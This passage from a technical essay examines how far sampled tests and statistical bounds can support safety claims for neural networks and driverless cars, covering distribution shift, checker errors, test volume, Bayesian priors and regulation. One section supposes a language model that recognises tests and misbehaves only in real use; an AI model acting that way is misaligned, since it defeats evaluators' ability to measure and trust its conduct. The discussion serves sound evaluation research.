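The proof replaces the jump from pass to fail with a ramp of width $m$. The ramp's average can rise by at most its steepest slope, $L/m$, times the average movement. For the toy classifier, $L$ is 2 and the best margin gives a limit of about 6.5%.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, claim a similar bound for losses that depend on the correct answer. They assume covariate shift, but their proof also treats the correct answers as having the same distribution at neighbouring inputs. Suppose a network always answers "cat", and a line separates cats from dogs. Because the network's output never changes, their bound implies that the error rate can't rise, yet moving the inputs slightly, from the cat side of the line to the dog side, raises it from 0 to 100%. To hold, the bound also needs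 the assumption that the correct answers change smoothly with the input.

The *Lévy-Prokhorov distance* allows both kinds of change. Up to a share $\rho$ of the inputs may change arbitrarily, and the rest may move by at most $\epsilon$. The failure probability in deployment is at most $\rho$ plus the probability, under the test distribution, that an input lies within $\epsilon$ of a failure. Certificates for single inputs can bound the second term. If 2,995 randomly drawn test inputs all have certificates that the answer stays right within $\epsilon$, the deployment failure rate is at most 0.1% plus $\rho$, with 95% confidence for the sampling step.

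Any set of input distributions that allows a share $\rho$ of arbitrary inputs has the same limitation. If the network fails on even one input, that input could make up the whole share, so the worst failure rate in the set is at least $\rho$. Certifying a failure rate below $\rho$ would therefore require proving that the network never fails, which is the exhaustive verification that sampling was meant to avoid.

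A mismatch between deployment inputs and the assumed distribution matters for the method in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2023). The method predicts how well a simulated robot will perform from its starting state and looks for a performance level that the robot will rarely fall below.

1. Simulate the robot from 200 starting states and train three small networks to predict its performance. The highest and lowest predictions for a state form an interval.
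2. Use a verifier to find the starting state on which the three networks disagree most.
3. Simulate 200 more runs near that state and retrain the networks. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twenty times.
4. Use the verifier to find the lowest prediction in the explored regions, and subtract a safety margin.

The claim is that performance stays above a given level at least 95% of the time, for every distribution that mixes the explored regions with a fixed share of anything else. In tests on ten simulated robots with 4 to 47 input values, more than 99% of 20,000 uniformly drawn runs performed above that level.

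The theorem assumes that training has found the exact minimum of a loss taken over the worst distributions in the family, which nobody can check in practice. It also does not account for the finite number of simulations. The experiments tested only one distribution in the family. On that distribution, ordinary conformal intervals had coverage of 91% to 100% against a target of 95%, while the intervals from Dutta and colleagues had coverage of at least 99%. The latter were about as wide as the ordinary intervals on some robots but 35 times as wide on a simple pendulum.

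A simpler method gives a comparable guarantee. If an engineer draws 4,200 starting states uniformly and records the worst performance, then with 95% confidence at least 99.9% of uniform draws will perform at least as well. If 1% of deployment states are arbitrary and the rest are uniform, at least 98.9% will still do so. The method of Dutta and colleagues may do better if deployment concentrates on one explored region, because the uniform sample may contain few states from that region.

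Not knowing how inputs depend on each other can also leave the failure probability very uncertain. Suppose a network fails only when two sensors are both in the top 1% of their ranges. If the sensors are independent, this happens once in 10,000 readings on average. If nobody knows how they are related, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1%, because a shared power supply, for example, could push both up at once. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) carries such partial information through a network and, without sampling, gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe output that hold for every distribution consistent with what the engineer knows.

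### Shifts that unlabelled data cannot reveal

All of these methods need an upper bound on the size of the shift, which can't be obtained from deployment data without further assumptions. Training a classifier to separate test inputs from deployment inputs gives only a lower bound. If it is right with probability $a$ on equal numbers of both, the total-variation distance is at least $2a-1$. A classifier that does no better than guessing may have missed a difference.

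In high dimensions, a large shift between test and deployment inputs can be impossible in practice to detect. Suppose the tests draw uniformly from the $10^{47}$ or so possible prompts of ten tokens, while deployment draws uniformly from a random one-millionth of them. An observer who doesn't know the subset can tell the two samples apart only when prompts start to repeat, which takes around $3 \times 10^{20}$ draws. If the network fails on exactly that subset, its failure rate is $10^{-6}$ in testing and 1 in deployment. Real shifts are usually easier to detect, but this example shows that no practical test can detect every large shift.

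A new source that provides a small share of inputs can also go undetected because the sample contains none of them. If a source provides 0.1% of inputs, 1,000 deployment inputs will include none from it 37% of the time. Showing that no new source provides more than one input in a million takes about 3 million inputs, and someone would have to recognise each of them as familiar.

The correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same. If a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, the scans look the same as before, but some of the old diagnoses are now wrong. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that any bound allowing for such changes must include a term that nobody can estimate from unlabelled data. This problem doesn't affect properties that a program can check from the input and output alone, such as whether a steering command stays within a limit. An engineer can count failures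 of those properties directly in deployment.

Detecting a shift also doesn't show how much coverage is lost. Standard shift tests raised alarms on all eight of Lee's tasks, where the loss ranged from zero to 77 points, and their results had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss. The alarms from one test mean little, because Lee counted any index value above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional threshold is 0.1.

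Lee proposes measuring how much a model's decisions depend on its single most important input, as a warning before deployment that coverage may drop. Across 16 tasks, this dependence had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the lost coverage. The measure worked for models built from sequences of decision trees, which Lee mainly tested. For neural networks, the correlation on the eight supply-chain tasks was 0.43, which could easily be chance.

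### Inputs that someone chooses

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the deployment distribution is fixed before anyone draws the calibration examples. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes *feedback covariate shift*, in which the new inputs depend on the data already collected. This happens whenever someone uses a model's predictions to choose which inputs to test next.

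Suppose a laboratory predicts the strength of 1,000 materials that are in fact equally strong. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.64. If the laboratory picks the material with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 3.2 too high, and the interval will almost certainly miss the true strength. Average coverage over all 1,000 materials is still 90%. If the selection rule is known exactly, the laboratory can calculate how much more often it would choose each input and weight the examples accordingly. Barber and colleagues cite Fannjiang and colleagues (2022), who do this when the statistician controls the choice.

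A safety guarantee can itself shift the deployment inputs. If a company publishes a failure rate of one in 10,000 for its driving system, customers may start to use it in fog, partly because they trust that rate. The company's testers rarely drove in fog, so the rate no longer applies, although it was correct for the conditions they tested.

An attacker can submit the same failing input every time, so the density ratio has no upper limit. A service can treat the share of adversarial users as a separate quantity, as SCARCE does, but that share can rise once an attack becomes public.

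### Models that can recognise a test

A model can also make tests unrepresentative by behaving differently when it detects them. Suppose a language model misbehaves on 1% of the tasks it classifies as real use and never on those it classifies as tests. It classifies one test in 1,000 as real use, and 90% of real tasks as real use. Its failure rate is then one in 100,000 in tests and 0.9% in deployment, which is 900 times higher. A run of 3,000 tests would find no failure 97% of the time. The testers would then claim a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for tests, but the rate in deployment would be nine times that bound.

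In this example, tasks that look real to the model are 900 times as common in deployment as in the tests, so the density-ratio bound holds exactly. The example also suggests a way to correct the estimate. Let $b$ be the share of tests that look real to the model. If the model behaves the same way on every task that looks real to it, the failure rate in deployment is at most the tested rate divided by $b$. When half of the tests look real, the deployment rate is therefore at most twice the tested rate, however well the model recognises the other half.

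However, $b$ is difficult to measure. Testers can ask the model whether it is being tested, but its answer may not match whatever feature changes its behaviour. They also can't calculate $b$ from the model's overall accuracy at telling tests from real use alone, because that figure includes the real tasks it classifies correctly.

Drawing the tests at random from records of real use removes most of the differences between testing and deployment that a model could detect. This works well for a single question and answer. An agent that browses websites or runs programs is harder to test this way, because the testers have to imitate the replies it would have received, and any flaw in the imitation could reveal the test. Some clues can't appear in past records. A model that changes its behaviour after a certain date would pass every test based on earlier records, unless the testers also change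 the date in its input.

Smoothing certificates avoid part of this problem because the system can compute them during deployment for each input it receives. The network receives the same kind of noisy copies during certification as during prediction, so the input contains no sign of a test. But the certificate covers only small changes to that input, and harmful behaviour that the model shows consistently in real use would be just as stable under those changes.

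## Whether sampled guarantees can support a safety claim

A developer who releases a system on the strength of sampled tests, without a proof, relies on an argument with four premises.

1. The tested inputs represent the inputs in use.
2. The checker that labels each output as a pass or a failure is right.
3. The failure rate that the tests establish is tolerable at the expected volume of use.
4. The system stays the same after testing.

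In a safety argument, statistics can only justify the step from test results to a bound on the failure probability. Each premise of the argument needs its own support, and if one is false, running more tests will not make the argument sound.

### Tests that represent use

Rare failures can become a hundred times more common when deployment inputs differ from the tested ones, as the last section showed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can run smoothly at one site and crash often at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

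The usual reply is to limit the claim to stated conditions and keep the system inside them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rates only with those of human drivers in the same places, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison covers no city with much snow, and it can't adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage by hour of the day.

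A system can also leave its stated conditions by mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane, and a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A developer has to add the probability of leaving the tested conditions to the failure rate measured inside them. If a car leaves those conditions on one trip in 10,000, tests inside them cannot support a failure rate below one in 10,000 unless the developer can show that most such trips end safely.

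### Failures that the checker misses

Suppose a language model answers questions about medicines, and its developer wants to show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous. That takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. An automatic checker catches every answer that recommends a forbidden combination of drugs, which happens once in 100,000 answers, but misses every dangerous dose, which happens once in 1,000. The checker has a 74% chance of finding no failures in the 30,000 tests, even though about 30 of the answers contain a dangerous dose. The developer would then claim an upper bound ten times lower than the true rate. A larger sample would bring the bound closer to one in 100,000, and so further from the true rate.

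A sampled guarantee can be badly wrong if the checker cannot recognise some kind of failure at all. If the checker instead catches half of all failures, whatever their kind, the bound on the true failure rate only doubles. But the developer has to know what share the checker catches, and can usually measure that only on failures that someone has already found.

Having people read a random sample of the answers that the checker passes saves no work at this failure rate, because they would have to read 30,000 without finding a failure, as many as without the checker. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) make the related point that, for ordinary programs, deciding whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

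Some properties, however, leave little room for labelling error. An airbag, for example, either deployed or did not. Comparisons also hold despite mislabelling when the difference is large. Human drivers in the United States fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even very minor contact. After correcting the human rate for this underreporting, Waymo finds that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers would have had. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

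Labelling mattered more in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. Its researchers judged that the police would have heard about only 22% of 736 reported incidents involving automated cars if a human had been driving, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. They still found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. A claimed failure rate of one in a million leaves no such margin for labelling errors, because a checker that misses a dangerous answer twice in a million is already too inaccurate to support it.

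### What the volume of use does to a small rate

If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A failure probability of one in a million gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a million uses, and a near certainty over ten million. To keep that chance at 5% over $N$ uses, the failure probability $p$ must be at most about $0.051/N$. Showing that $p$ is this low with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ tests without a failure, so a developer would have to run about 58 tests for every future use of the system.

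Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees $t_0$ hours of operation without a failure should give a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

to another $t$ hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of a further 1,000 is therefore 50%, and a 95% chance would take 19,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the system must first run for a billion hours.

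A common requirement in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition in $10^9$ flight hours, which Littlewood and Strigini defend as reasonable. If a system just meets this requirement, the probability that it causes at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test of this kind would take. A system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Neural networks run much faster than real time, but testing them would still take too long. To meet the same target, a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second has to fail on fewer than about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ of them. At a million runs a second,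 showing this with 95% confidence would take 34 years, even if every run counted as an independent test.

Running several different systems and taking a vote does not solve the problem. Suppose two networks each fail on one input in 100,000. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in $10^{10}$ inputs. But if all the failures occur on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each network independently fails once in 1,000, they fail together once in $10^8$ inputs, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, and combining the versions improved reliability by much less than independence would predict.

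Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average time to the first failure drops from 1.14 million years to 16 days. An emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act is closer to this case than a flight controller, provided testers can generate realistic emergencies and judge the responses quickly.

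### Driverless miles

For driverless cars, the natural standard is the rate of traffic deaths with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, puts this at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by driving them before release.

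Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove about 50 million of those miles after the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so the total has very probably passed 275 million since June. But those miles include at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and an oncoming car struck the rider, according to federal records cited in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. This death counts because the human rate includes every death regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

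Even at 435 million miles, the comparison would be rough because the national rate includes motorcycles and rural highways. Waymo advises against using national averages for its city driving. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Claims about less severe outcomes can be tested much sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles can be enough to test a claim about injuries, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had. Drawing a conclusion about deaths alone from such figures requires assuming that the cars avoid fatal crashes about as well as they avoid injuries.

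The miles also don't refute Kalra and Paddock, whose argument concerned evidence available before release. Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers.

### Changes after testing

Each time developers correct a fault, retrain a network or add a feature, they produce a system that nobody has tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program again for a long time without a failure.

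Repairs also bring smaller gains as a program improves, because the most frequent faults show up first. In tests of one command and control system, engineers estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. Between those estimates, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to failure grew less than fourfold.

A developer can answer this objection by repeating the tests with fresh inputs after every change. For an image classifier whose properties a program can check, 30,000 runs may take less than a minute. When the tests need human judges or miles on the road, the developer bears the full expense again for each new version. Waymo's 271.3 million miles span many software releases. To decide whether a new configuration is ready for release, the company uses a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence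 that the risk is acceptable, rather than the mileage total.

### What earlier evidence adds

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND calculation. Strigini argues that its conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the system nor its use changes. Developers usually have other evidence, such as simulations, design reviews and a record of similar products, and they can use Bayesian statistics to take it into account.

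A full prior distribution is hard to defend, since few engineers can say how likely every possible failure rate is. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The assessor states one belief, for example that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon_0$ with probability $\theta$, and the method uses the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Suppose the goal is to show that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, which is larger than $\varepsilon_0$. The least favourable prior puts the whole of $\theta$ at $\varepsilon_0$, where a good system is most likely to fail a test, and everything else just above $\varepsilon$, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After $n$ tests without a failure, the probability that the goal holds is at least

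$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon_0)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon_0)^n+(1-\theta)(1-\varepsilon)^n}.$$

The table shows how many clean tests it takes to be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000, when the prior belief is that it is at most one in 100,000.

| Prior belief $\theta$ | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without any prior, the classical formula requires 2,995 clean tests. An assessor who is 95% sure at the start needs no tests, so the conclusion rests entirely on the prior. If an assessor claims to be 90% sure at the start but only half of such systems are that good, 755 clean tests justify about 68% confidence in the worst case, instead of 95%.

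The prior therefore has to come from evidence other than the tests, such as the record of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees $k$ successes in $k$ projects should expect the next to succeed with probability $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight earlier systems, all successful and similar to the new one. In their example, a successful system has a failure probability of at most one in 100,000, and showing this takes about 300,000 failure-free tests or uses per system. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could measure how similar two software projects are, and found little numerical evidence for the strong claims made for particular development methods.

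### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proposal ranks verifiers from tests, the weakest, to formal proofs, the strongest. It also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, so a guarantee need not rule out every failure. A bound from random tests in a simulator is similar, but it has a small probability of being false.

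Critics of the proposal object that a proof applies only to a formal model of a product and its environment, and the real ones may differ from it. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem in 1993. In other branches of engineering, a safety margin can absorb such differences, but software has no obvious equivalent of building a bridge twice as strong as necessary. If a proof turns out to be mistaken, it also gives no information about the true failure rate.

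*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses gaps in the world model by calling for a model that covers all relevant future effects and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. But caution can make a proof impossible. In 48 of the 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos that Understanding AI examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Nobody can prove that the car will never be in a collision if the world model allows such crashes, and if the model excludes them, the proof leaves out the most common kind of serious crash. A developer could weaken the specification to "the car never causes a collision", but someone would then have to define "causes" precisely enough for a verifier, which brings back the difficulty of labelling failures.

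The proposal does have an advantage over a bare set of tests, because a world model makes its assumptions explicit and engineers can check them one at a time. They can also use sampling for the parts that nobody can describe exactly. Geng and colleagues took this approach with a car that had a laser scanner, using sampled bounds on the sensor's errors and a proof for the mechanics.

Reliability engineers also combine evidence from proofs and random tests numerically. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a proof is correct and its model fits the system, in which case the system never fails. In the other 1% of cases, the failure probability could be anything. The system then passes as many random tests as it will have uses. In the worst case, the failure probability gives the system an even chance of passing all the tests and an even chance of failing in use. The chance of any failure in use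 is then at most about 0.25%. With the tests alone, the formula of Littlewood and Strigini gives a 50% chance of failure.

If there are only a hundredth as many tests as uses, the limit is about 0.95%, barely below the 1% doubt about the proof. Nearly all the confidence in a widely used system therefore comes from the proof, and the 99% confidence in the proof needs as much justification as any other prior. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet.

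### What the rules accept

Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours does not cover software faults. Regulators assess software mainly by looking at how the developer wrote and tested it. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from data about development, such as the rate at which testers find defects. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's stated reason is that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

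IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives statistics a larger role. It recommends random testing, most strongly at the highest of its four safety levels, but notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. The difficulty depends on how often the system has to act. For a system that acts only on demand, the highest level requires a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, which 30,000 realistic demands without a failure can establish. For a system that works continuously, it requires fewer than one dangerous failure in $10^8$ hours. Showing that takes about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 34,000 years for a single system.

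US federal rules for driverless cars require companies to report crashes, but generally not the miles their cars have driven. The insurance researchers could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteered its mileage. The reports can lead to an investigation after an accident, but the rules set no failure rate that a car must meet before release.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. It sets no numerical failure rate, confidence level or minimum sample size, so a developer could meet this requirement with a sampled estimate.
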